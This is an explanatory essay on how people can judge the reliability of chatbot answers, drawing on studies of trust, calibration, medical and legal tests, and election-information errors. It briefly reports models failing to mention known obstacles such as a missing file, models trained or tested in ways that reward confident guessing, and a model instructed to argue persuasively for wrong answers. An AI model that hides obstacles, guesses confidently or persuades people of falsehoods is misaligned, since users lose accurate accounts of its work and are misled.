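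Pyae's survey mainly tested whether people who trust chatbots more check them less, and Pyae found no sign that they do. The correlation between trust and checking was 0.01, with a margin of error from −0.15 to 0.17. A correlation of −1 would mean that checking always fell as trust rose, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. After Pyae removed five people who had given the same response to every question, the correlation was −0.12. A weak tendency to check less is therefore possible, but a strong one is unlikely among people like those surveyed, mostly young students of computing or engineering.

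Pyae asked whether people "generally trust the chatbot's answers", which is about their overall opinion of it. People can hold a high opinion of a chatbot and still check its answers, just as an editor routinely checks the names in a good writer's work. Trust may have more influence on what people conclude when they check than on whether they check. In the experiment with the three aids, people who trusted the model more also accepted more of its answers, with a correlation of 0.57. However, they reported their trust after the task, so accepting many answers may have raised it.

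Encountering errors may lead people to check answers more. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, where models more often give answers that do not fit local conditions. Among those who had encountered unreliable or poorly supported answers, 91.5% said they verified models' answers, compared with 80.8% of the others. Checking could also be the cause, since people who check more will find more errors.

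### Whether only those who know the answer can spot an error

In the study of three aids, Irons and colleagues chose subjects that their participants were unlikely to know about, but people who could look things up in the full article still caught about three quarters of the errors. This is evidence against one step in the argument that unchecked answers are useless, the claim that only someone who could have found the answer unaided can spot an error.

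Without such a text, catching a wrong answer depends heavily on what people already know. Participants in the entrance-exam study said whether they could solve each problem themselves before they saw the model's answer. The table shows how often they then judged correctly whether the answer was right. Guessing would give 50%.

| Participant's own view of the problem | Saw only the answer | Saw the reasoning trace | Saw arguments for and against |
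|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 80.0% | 63.6% | 61.5% |
| Might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Cannot solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% | 56.7% |

People who could not solve a problem and saw only the answer did no better than guessing, as expected from the argument. With a reasoning trace they were right 59% of the time, which is better but still a poor basis for an important decision. Among people who knew the answer, those who saw extra text scored lower, but this may mean little because few participants knew any answers and each group contained different people.

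In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss physics, probability and logic questions with a model. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers instructed the model to argue for one of them as persuasively as it could. The first conversation was about a question the student felt sure of. Students who disagreed with the model in that conversation switched to its answer 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong, so students who started with the right answer kept it in 43% of cases.

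On the questions they were least sure about, students in the first experiment accepted wrong answers 82% of the time and right ones 76% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. They could not tell good arguments from bad ones on subjects they knew little about. The conditions were unusually hard, because ordinary assistants are not instructed to defend wrong answers. A later experiment with 420 students showed that the model's arguments had an effect. The model argued against the right answer each student was most confident in. After a conversation, 42% gave up that answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line statement of the wrong one.

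Jones and colleagues also looked at whether students became warier of a model that kept making mistakes. Some students had four conversations with a model that was wrong every time, and then a fifth about the answer they were surest of. Of those who had learned the correct answer after each conversation, 21% gave up their right answer in the fifth, compared with 48% of those who had not. People who ask about unfamiliar subjects often never find out which answers were wrong, so they cannot learn from them.

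People who could find the right answer also do not always try. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people were given short reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The puzzles needed a little thought but no special knowledge. Participants could ask an assistant that the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. People working alone solved about 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to the assistant solved 71% when it was right but only 31% when it was wrong, so some of them must have accepted wrong answers to puzzles they could have solved.

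People who do not know an answer can also say so, but they may do this less often when they can consult a language model. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose these questions because the model nearly always got them wrong. In one of their five experiments, people without the model declined to answer 17% of the time and were right 28% of the time. People who could consult it declined 1% of the time and were right 10% of the time, but their average confidence was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without it.

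When a correct answer earned ten cents and a wrong one lost ten, people asked the model for help a little less often and got 17% right instead of 10%, but they still almost never declined to answer. In another experiment, the model's advice appeared unasked, as it does above many search results, and had the same effect. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions the model would get wrong, so they didn't measure how often models mislead people in general. But the results suggest that a wrong answer can harm even someone who had no opinion before, by replacing their correct belief that they didn't know.

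The studies do not show that specialists always catch more errors, even though they know more. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a test in which education experts reviewed a model's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the altered ratings and wrongly objected to 10% of the good ones. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. They seldom changed their own ratings afterwards, so an expert who missed an error did not necessarily adopt it.

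By comparison, members of the public caught 74% of errors with an article in front of them. Confirming where a study took place is easier than judging a lesson, so this does not show that they are better checkers than education experts. But it suggests that what people can compare an answer with may matter as much as their training. The numbered argument holds for a person who has only the answer and no knowledge of the subject, but not for someone who has a source they can read. It also overstates experts' reliability, since they sometimes give up a right answer for a wrong one.

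### Signs that a check is failing

People who miss errors usually do not notice, so they need other signs that their checking has stopped working. Some of these signs come from a study by Liu and colleagues, summarised by Blanchard and colleagues. The study recorded how 77 people worked with a model whose answers contained planted false information, and compared those who relied on it too much with the rest.

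- The checker approves nearly everything. If 10% of a model's answers are wrong, there is only about a 0.5% chance that 50 of them contain no error, so someone who has approved 50 in a row has almost certainly missed some.
- The checker reads the explanation and stops there. An explanation can show that an answer makes sense, but a wrong answer often makes sense too.
- The check consists of asking the model whether it is sure. The reply comes from the same system that made the claim.
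- The user copies whole paragraphs without having first read the task or the document. Liu and colleagues saw this more often among people who relied on the model too much.
- The user hesitates over a claim and then accepts it anyway. This was also more common among those people, and it wastes a doubt that might have led to a useful check.

Someone who checks answers regularly can also measure their own detection rate, as the researchers did. A colleague alters some answers known to be right, mixes them with others, and counts how many of the changes the checker finds. The changes should resemble the model's real mistakes, because large errors are easier to spot. Ten altered answers are too few, since a person who finds three of them could have a true detection rate of about 7% to 65%. Finding 15 out of 50 would narrow the range to about 18% to 45%.

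## Reading how sure the model sounds

Someone who has nothing to compare an answer with can still notice how it is worded. A human expert's wording is some evidence of competence. A lawyer who talks easily about notice periods and waivers has probably spent years on tenancy law, because it is hard to learn to use a profession's vocabulary correctly without learning much of the profession too.

Suppose 90% of people who know tenancy law use its terms correctly, and 10% of people who don't know it do. A tenant who is 50% confident that an adviser knows the subject should be 90% confident after hearing the adviser use the terms correctly. But developers train language models on huge amounts of legal text, so a model can use the terms correctly even when its answer is wrong. If it uses them correctly in 99% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones, correct terms should only raise the tenant's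 confidence in an answer from 50% to 51%.

Cunningham sketches the problem as a formula for what a reader sees:

s = q + p

The quality of a piece of work and its polish used to go together, so a reader's overall impression was a reliable guide to quality. Language models easily produce polished writing, with correct spelling and a discipline's idioms, so poor work can now be as polished as good work.

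Suppose a reader's impression of an answer is its quality plus its polish, and that a good answer has a quality of 8 and a poor one 3. When polish matched quality, the impressions were 16 and 6. If a model gives both answers a polish of 9, they become 17 and 12. A reader with perfectly precise impressions could subtract 9 from each and recover the quality, which Cunningham's sketch doesn't account for. But a layperson's impressions are rough. If they can be off by up to 4 points either way, a layperson could always tell the two answers apart when polish matched quality, whereas an impression of 14 could now come from either one.

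As impressions become less reliable, readers should give more weight to other evidence, such as the author's reputation. Cunningham quotes a prediction that this will happen in research and hurt junior researchers most. He also expects an opposite effect, because models may make it easier to check quality directly, and readers who can do that don't need to rely on reputation.

### Legal advice from lawyers and from a model

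Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, tested how people respond to a model's legal advice when they don't know who wrote it. Three British lawyers and ChatGPT (GPT-4o) answered the same 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. UK participants read nine answers from each source and rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

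| Participants | Knew who wrote the advice | Average for the model | Average for the lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | No | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| 78 | No | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| 50 | Yes | 7.42 | 7.30 |

People who did not know the source were somewhat more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyer's. Among those who knew, the difference was small and could be due to chance. Another 110 people tried to guess the source. Given one text of each kind, they would have rated the lawyer's text as more likely to come from a lawyer 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

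The model's answers were shorter, averaging 124 words compared with 170, but scored as harder to read. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality, though they did not test this. They also did not assess whether the advice was right, so the preference was not necessarily a mistake.

A more certain answer can be less careful. In one example, the questioner's father had received a ticket under section 5(1)(a) of the "Road Traffic Offenses law" after getting stuck on a speed bump. The model used that name and described what the section prohibited. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, and explained that the offence depended on whether a traffic order covered that road. The lawyer's answer sounds less certain because it addresses gaps in the question that the model's answer ignores.

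A caution is much more useful when it names something that would change the answer, but the cautions in the model's answers were mostly general. For example, a tenant asked about a landlord who had agreed to a dog and later pointed to a "no pets" clause. According to the model, the outcome depended on "the specifics of the agreement, relevant laws, and potential legal recourse", which is true of almost any dispute. The lawyer warned that the landlord's spoken promise might not count if the lease said that any changes had to be in writing, which the tenant can check.

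### Calibration

A source can also state its confidence as a number. It is well calibrated if the numbers match how often its answers are right.

| Source | Answers given at 90% confidence | Number right |
|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 100 | 90 |
| Overconfident | 100 | 70 |
| Underconfident | 100 | 98 |

Someone who knew an overconfident source's record could read its "90%" as 70% and still use it. To show which answers need checking, a source must give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Researchers measure this by pairing right answers with wrong ones at random and calculating how often the right one has the higher confidence. The score is 50% if confidence is unrelated to accuracy and 100% if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

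In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used this measure to compare models with their users. They calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible responses. Chatbot users do not normally see these probabilities. Participants read the question and the model's explanation, then estimated the chance that the model's answer was right.

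| Questions and model | Score for the model's internal confidence | Score for people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| Multiple choice, PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
| Trivia, GPT-4o | 78% | 59% |

The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to people. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. That may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models got only 50% to 55% of these questions right, and participants may have been thinking of the models' usual performance.

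A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were less confident in an answer when it began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". Longer explanations also made people more confident, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. People scored 54% on this with the long explanations and 57% when they saw only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was, a difference that could be due to chance.

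Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. People's estimates in those cases were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, however, because a person can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one. A tenant can still benefit from an accurate "I am not sure", because she can take that question to a lawyer.

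These models are old, and few calibration results are available for the leading models of 2026. The closest figures are error rates. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra that the model's listed hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% within about three hours. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available models performed.

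Even a revision this small could change what a user should do. The office manager's ten-minute check, which catches 80% of errors in her invoice formulas, is worth doing only if the model's error rate is above about 2.3%. If OpenAI's figures applied to her formulas, she should check every formula if the error rate is 4.2% and none if it is 2%.

*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) describes a test in which an older model, GPT-4.1, estimated the chance that a student would get each step of a problem right, rather than the chance that its own answers were right. Its estimates were too high by an average of 33 percentage points, and by 47 points when it had more background information. They were also almost unrelated to which steps the students got right. Yet the model gave similar estimates when the researchers repeated the test, so getting the same number twice doesn't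 show that the number is accurate.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of 2025, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Users can sometimes expose a guess the same way, by asking an obscure question several times in separate conversations. At least some of the answers are wrong if they differ, though matching answers may all contain the same mistake.

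Kalai and colleagues argue that models are fairly well calibrated after the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. Later stages can change this. Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that this rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct.

The tests that developers use to compare models also reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 30 and scores 70. The second guesses on those 30, gets six right and 24 wrong, and scores 76. Letting a model search the web does not remove this incentive, because guessing can still raise its score when the search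 finds nothing useful.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a confidence target, t, in the instructions. A right answer would still score 1 and "I don't know" would score 0, but a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. If a model's answer has a chance p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points.

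| Chance that the answer is right | Average score with no penalty | Average score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

With the 3-point penalty, the cautious model still scores 70, while the guesser's 24 wrong answers reduce its score from 76 to 4. Some human exams, including India's engineering entrance exam and formerly the American SAT, penalize wrong answers for the same reason.

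Users could put a similar rule in their own questions and set the confidence target according to the stakes. The tenant, for example, could pay a lawyer $200 for advice that is wrong 3% of the time. If her deposit is $2,000, the fee and the remaining risk cost her $260 on average, or 13% of the deposit. She should therefore act on the model's answer only if it is at least 87% likely to be right, and could ask the model to say "I don't know" when its confidence is lower. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models can follow such a rule, so she would need evidence that hers does.

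### Obstacles that the model does not mention

A model can also mislead by leaving something out. Suppose the office manager asks a model that can open files to add up last year's twelve electricity bills, and the file for March is missing. If the model adds up the other eleven and reports the total without mentioning March, its arithmetic is correct and nothing in the wording suggests a problem.

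OpenAI tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it released in November 2026, mention obstacles that block their work, such as a missing file. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests they failed to do so more often than GPT-6 Astra, though they scored about the same as that model on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's description of these as "known obstacles". If the models had already come across the obstacles, they could have reported them without further work.

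OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The office manager could similarly ask the model to list every file it opened, every file it could not open, and anything it assumed. Because the same model would write the list, she should check it against something independent, which here only means counting whether it includes all twelve files.

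Calibration scores can miss this problem. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that the usual measures were designed for classification, while models that work as agents repeatedly decide whether to act, gather evidence, verify a result or ask for help. A model that skips the March file has made such a decision without stating any confidence that a researcher could check against the facts.

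### When stated confidence is worth using

Human experts are often overconfident too, and a surgeon who says "definitely" may be no more reliable than one who says "probably". Weather forecasters are a well-known exception. They forecast the probability of rain every day and find out the next day whether it rained, so they can learn how often their 70% forecasts come true. A surgeon like Dr Shah rarely gets such clear feedback on whether an operation was needed.

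Schneiders and colleagues note that lawyers tend to hedge, partly because they could lose their reputation or licence. This can make a lawyer sound less sure than the evidence warrants, while a model often sounds too sure. A client who judges them by tone may therefore trust the less reliable one. With either source, the client needs to know how often its confident answers have been right.

A user can test whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy by asking it questions whose answers are already known, such as old, settled cases. The user asks each question in a new conversation, has the model give its confidence in each answer as a percentage, and then counts the right answers at each level of confidence.

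| Model | Right when confidence was 90% or more | Right when confidence was lower |
|---|---|---|
| A | 67 of 70 (96%) | 23 of 30 (77%) |
| B | 63 of 70 (90%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |

The tenant with the $2,000 deposit can lower her average cost by using Model A's confidence. If she accepts its high-confidence answers and takes the rest to the lawyer, her average cost is $140, including $2 for her time with the model. Accepting every answer would cost her $202 on average, and going straight to the lawyer would cost $260. This assumes that the lawyer is as accurate on the questions Model A answers with less confidence as on the others. With Model B, she would gain nothing by treating high-confidence answers differently from the rest.

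The exact percentages matter less than whether they separate good answers from bad ones. If Model A had written "99%" on the first group and "95%" on the second, it would have been overconfident, but the tenant could have used its percentages in the same way once she knew its record. If a model's percentages are unrelated to which answers are right, she cannot fix them by adjusting them.

The test needs a fair number of questions. If a model gets nine of ten high-confidence answers right, its true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. If it gets 45 of 50 right, the range narrows to about 78% to 97%. The questions should also resemble the ones the user will ask, since a model's stated confidence may be reliable on tenancy law but not on drug doses. Famous questions make a poor test because their answers may have been in the model's training data. The user should repeat the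 test when the model changes, since a new version can express doubt differently.

Most people won't run such a test for a single question. They should give little weight to a confident tone but take a specific doubt seriously. If the model writes that the deadline depends on whether a tenant gave her landlord a forwarding address, the tenant can check whether she did.

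## Judging a model by test scores and past answers

Users who learn little from a model's tone can look at how often it has been right. Its test scores resemble the credentials on Goldman's list, and its past answers resemble a human expert's track record. Both are evidence, but people have learned to interpret such evidence about humans, and some of what they would infer from it about a doctor does not hold for a model.

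### What a licence adds to an examination

A medical licence is evidence of more than a passed examination. In the United States, for example, doctors also have to finish medical school and spend at least a year treating patients under supervision. During that time, senior doctors can see whether a trainee notices what a patient has left out and asks for help when a case is too difficult. They can hold back someone who knows the textbook but keeps failing to do these things.

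The examination is also better evidence about a person than about a model. Hardly anyone could learn to answer hundreds of questions about heart disease without picking up related skills, such as recognising which patients need a specialist today, so examiners can test a sample of a medical student's skills and assume much of the rest. A model learns mainly from text, and it may answer the examination questions very well without being reliable at the related skills. It may be good at those too, but someone has to test them separately.

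Current models do very well on medical examination questions. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) report tests from October 2026 on MedQA, a public collection of these questions. They gave 1,273 US questions, each with four options, to 15 configurations of general language models (models with particular settings). GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest, with 1,233 right answers, or 96.9%. Eleven of the 15 scored between 94% and 97%, and the lowest scored 78%.

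GPT-6.1 Sol should get about 3% of further questions of the same kind wrong, with a margin of error from 2.3% to 4.3%. That is a good reason to prefer it to the model that scored 78%, but no reason to prefer it to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which got one fewer question right.

Unlike a patient's own question, each examination question comes with four options, one of which is certain to be right. If GPT-6.1 Sol picked at random whenever it did not know the answer, it would have been right by luck a quarter of the time. Its 40 wrong answers would then imply about 53 questions that it could not answer, or 4.2%. The examination questions also assume that the information supplied is enough to choose an answer. A patient may forget to mention the pills she takes, and then the best reply is to ask about them or send her to a doctor. A model that asked for more information in this test would have scored nothing.

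Some of the questions may also have been in the models' training data. Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025) point out in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* that developers disclose broad categories of training data but conceal the specifics, so outsiders can seldom check. If GPT-6.1 Sol had memorised the answers to half the questions, all 40 errors would have come from the other half, and its error rate on new questions would be about 6.3% instead of 3.1%.

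Freyer and colleagues chose MedQA to compare models under equal conditions, not as a full measure of clinical reasoning. Even a model that reasons well may not help the person using it. In an Oxford trial, members of the public who used high-scoring models did not get similarly good results.

### What people infer from one right answer

Most users probably judge a model by trying it on a few questions, without ever looking up a test score. They infer from its answers what else it can do, as they would with a person. Someone who can solve a calculus problem can almost certainly add, because people learn to add first. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this way of extending a judgment from one question to another the human generalization function.

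To measure how a language model's past answers change people's expectations of it, researchers asked people how likely a model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. The survey didn't name a particular model, and it collected 18,972 responses about questions from 79 kinds of task, including mathematics, law and literature.

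For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change people's estimate for the other. The changes people did make were consistent, and they were more common after a wrong answer than after a right one. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict these changes from the text of the two questions. Given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that had not, the model correctly identified which was which 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was right.

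Vafa and colleagues then compared the predicted estimates with the real answers of eight models. When they assumed that a user relies on a model if it seems more than 50% likely to be right, people's expectations best matched GPT-4, the most capable of the eight. When they raised the threshold to 99%, people's expectations matched GPT-4 worst and the much weaker Alpaca best.

A hypothetical example from the same paper shows how a better model can leave its user worse off. Two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is easier. The second model is therefore at least as good as the first on every question. Suppose a user has 100 questions in each of the three subjects. A user of the first model soon learns to ask only the arithmetic questions and gets 100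 right answers. A user who has seen the second model solve advanced problems may ask it all 300 questions, and 100 of the answers will be wrong.

Real models made similar errors. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, answered a question about consumer spending correctly and then got a basic sum wrong. It also worked out where one football player ended up after several position swaps, but failed on an almost identical problem.

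The high-stakes result rests on a small difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and Alpaca 0.392. At that setting, the score is roughly how much people would doubt the model, on average, on questions it gets wrong, so they would doubt GPT-4 only about one percentage point less than Alpaca on such questions. The estimates in this comparison also came from the trained model, not directly from people. Vafa and colleagues did not test whether the same inferences work better for human experts, though they probably do, since people learn most subjects in roughly the same order.

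*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tested 32 models on sums, anagrams, geography, science and text-editing tasks. It rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on a survey of people's expectations. The models made more mistakes on questions that people considered harder, so a user's sense of difficulty was a useful guide. However, the models also failed at some very easy questions, so users could not safely assume that a model would answer an easy question correctly. No Llama model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty.

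The wording of a question could matter too. Zhou and colleagues describe a user who has seen a model add 50-digit numbers and is then baffled when it fails at "Add 3913 and 92" but gets "3913 + 92 =" right. The newer models in their study declined to answer much less often than the older ones, and gave wrong answers to many of the questions the older ones had declined. People asked to judge the models' answers rarely mistook wrong answers for right ones on easy sums and many of the anagrams, but on the other tasks they accepted too many wrong answers even when the questions were easy.

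Both studies are now dated. Zhou and colleagues left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering, and a model with a calculator should get 3913 + 92 right. In a separate document, they collected dozens of examples of similar failures in newer models, including o1-preview, an early reasoning model, but these were anecdotes. Nobody seems to have repeated either study with the leading models of 2026, so it is unclear whether people can now predict models' mistakes better.

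In their recent medical test, Freyer and colleagues also tested 13 "decision models", which choose among fixed options and give a probability for each. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one from the same model, the right answer had the higher probability in 77% to 90% of pairs, depending on the model. The models' errors were therefore partly predictable, but this prediction relied on their probabilities rather than on what people find easy.

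But a user who had learned how reliable one model's probabilities were could not have assumed the same of another's. Among answers with a probability of at least 90%, the average probability was about 98% for both JEV and Solar Decide, while JEV got 98.3% of these answers right and Solar Decide got 89.2%. Someone who had learned to take JEV's probabilities literally would have expected Solar Decide to make about 2 mistakes in 100 such answers, when it made about 11.

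### Seven chatbots and the rules for voting

Models that score about the same on a broad test can differ greatly on a narrow one. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a nonprofit commissioned a study that asked seven chatbots questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports the October results. On voting logistics, such as deadlines and required steps, 13.9% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the mistake could have misled a voter, for example into going to vote on the wrong day.

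| Chatbot | Answers on voting that were wrong or outdated |
|---|---|
| Claude | 1 in 3 |
| Copilot | 1 in 4 |
| ChatGPT | 1 in 10 |
| All seven | 13.9% |

The other four were Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google's search engine. Assuming every chatbot answered the same number of questions, these four averaged about 7%. Results varied more by chatbot than by question.

A voter could not have guessed this from the medical test, on which Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 95.1%, less than two percentage points below the top score. The voting study may have used a different version of Claude, but the tasks also differ. The medical knowledge tested in exams changes slowly, while registration deadlines vary by state and change with each election. A chatbot that relies on its training data or an old web page will often give outdated answers, however capable the model is.

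McQue (2026) covered the study for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' responses. Anthropic said the researchers had done part of the work through an interface for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers there with those on the web and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. OpenAI said that an experiment meant to elicit a particular response did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. It seems to have been referring to a separate test, in which NPR tried to get chatbots to recommend candidates.

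Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because the same model can give different answers in different products. The nonprofit's comparison is some evidence against the objection in this case, though the nonprofit ran it internally. If Microsoft's changes worked, the figure for Copilot is now too high.

Other tests of chatbots on elections found higher error rates. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports that nearly a third of the voting answers in one study were incomplete or outdated. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes another study, in which nearly 36% of answers to election questions contained at least one factual error. These figures do not contradict the 13.9%, because each study used different questions and a different definition of a bad answer. A user therefore needs to know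 what the researchers asked and what they counted as wrong before relying on a published error rate.

### Building a track record

People who often ask the same kind of question can measure the error rate themselves. The office manager could ask a model for a series of spreadsheet formulas and check each one thoroughly. Suppose she finds no errors. If the model's error rate is e, the chance that n answers in a row are all right is

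(1 − e)ⁿ

If a model has an error rate of 5%, the chance of 59 right answers in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. A model that was wrong at least 5% of the time would therefore produce such a run less than once in 20 attempts, so 59 right answers in a row support an error rate under 5% with 95% confidence. It takes 299 to support a rate under 1%. In general, if a model makes no errors in n answers, its error rate is below about 3/n at the same confidence level. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3.

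A good model can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 1%, it has a 45% chance of making at least one mistake in 59 answers. If the model makes one mistake, the office manager would need 93 answers in total to support the same conclusion, that its error rate is under 5%. She should choose the number of answers and the number of mistakes she will allow before she starts. If she keeps going until the results look good, or discards a bad run and begins again, even a poor model may eventually pass.

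The rule also assumes that she catches every mistake. Otherwise, a clean run may contain errors she missed. The table shows the highest error rate consistent with a clean run, at 95% confidence.

| Answers checked, no errors found | She catches every error | She catches 80% | She catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 17.4% | 46.4% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 6.2% | 16.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.7% | 9.8% |
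| 299 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 3.3% |

If she catches 30% of errors, finding none in 299 answers supports only the conclusion that the error rate is under 3.3%. Her usual ten-minute check on invoice formulas is worth making when the error rate is above about 2.3%, so this record would not justify dropping it. Fewer but more thorough checks would be better evidence. If she caught every error, about 130 clean answers would be enough to justify dropping the check.

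The office manager's test questions have to resemble the ones she will ask later. In the election study, 5.1% of answers to all questions contained a clear factual error, while 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The two figures count errors somewhat differently, but a voter who tested a chatbot on candidates' biographies would probably be too confident in its answers about deadlines. She should pick her test questions at random from her real work. If she picks the easiest ones to check, the record may look too good, since models may also be best at those. The questions also need to differ from one another, because asking for the same formula in 59 wordings is not much better than asking once.

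The model and its settings also have to stay the same. In the medical test, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 scored 94.5% when it reasoned before answering and 85.0% with reasoning turned off. A company can change a setting like this, or replace the model behind a chatbot, without changing the name users see. A surgeon's skill rarely changes that quickly. After an update, the old record is still some evidence, but the user should test the model again before relying on the same limit.

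The conditions are strict, but a model can meet them much more easily than a human expert can. GPT-6.1 Sol typically took about 2.5 seconds to answer a medical question, and all 1,273 answers cost about $1.09. A surgeon who performs a certain operation 100 times a year needs about three years to perform 299, and every failure harms a patient. Researchers can also give every model the same questions, but they can't have Dr Shah and Dr Berg operate on the same 200 patients. Those two surgeons were hard to compare because Berg took on more of the difficult cases. A model's test result is also useful to everyone who asks the same version similar questions.

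Establishing the right answers takes the most work. The medical questions came with an answer key, but the tenant would have to look up 59 deadlines to make one, which isn't worth doing for a single deposit. She would do better to look for a published test of models on tenancy law, preferably in her own state. For some advice, such as whether the patient with leg pain needs an operation, nobody can establish the right answer even afterwards, so the patient's case can't be used to judge the surgeon or model that advised her.

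## Who answers for a wrong answer

A patient who cannot judge her surgeon's advice may still have some reason to believe it, because a surgeon who regularly gives bad advice could lose patients, a lawsuit or a licence. A language model cannot lose any of these, so its users need another reason to believe it, or someone else who will answer for its mistakes.

### What an expert stands to lose

Suppose the tenant asks a lawyer how long she has to challenge her landlord's deductions. The lawyer charges $200 and expects a wrong answer to cost $2,000 in refunds, lost clients and possible claims for negligence. If the answer has a chance p of being right, giving it earns the lawyer, in dollars, an average of

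200 − (1 − p) × 2,000

This is above zero only when p is more than 90%. So even a lawyer who cared only about money would look up the answer or decline the question when less than 90% sure. The tenant can't judge the answer, but she can infer that the lawyer was fairly confident because the lawyer was willing to give it.

The inference is weaker if clients seldom discover mistakes. If they discover only one wrong answer in five, the lawyer's expected loss from a mistake falls to $400, and answering pays whenever p is above 50%. The tenant will probably find out if she misses a deadline, but a patient may never find out that an operation was unnecessary. The inference also fails if the lawyer is overconfident, because a possible loss won't deter a lawyer who sees no risk of it.

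A model has no money or clients to lose, but its training can penalise wrong answers. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, with a confidence target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one gains one. Training a model to score well under that rule would discourage it from answering doubtful questions, as the risk of losing money or clients discourages the lawyer. However, the tenant usually can't find out how a developer scored its model's guesses, whereas she can easily find out that a lawyer has a licence to lose.

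### Whether a model's text is testimony

In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, TsviBT argues that people who assert something commit themselves to meaning the words in the usual sense, believing the claim for good reasons, and answering questions about it. Listeners keep a rough record of how each speaker's claims turn out, often by subject, so they may trust one friend about mathematics and another about photography. Speakers who are wrong can admit a mistake, but they cheat if they reply that they were only posting a model's output and never meant it seriously.

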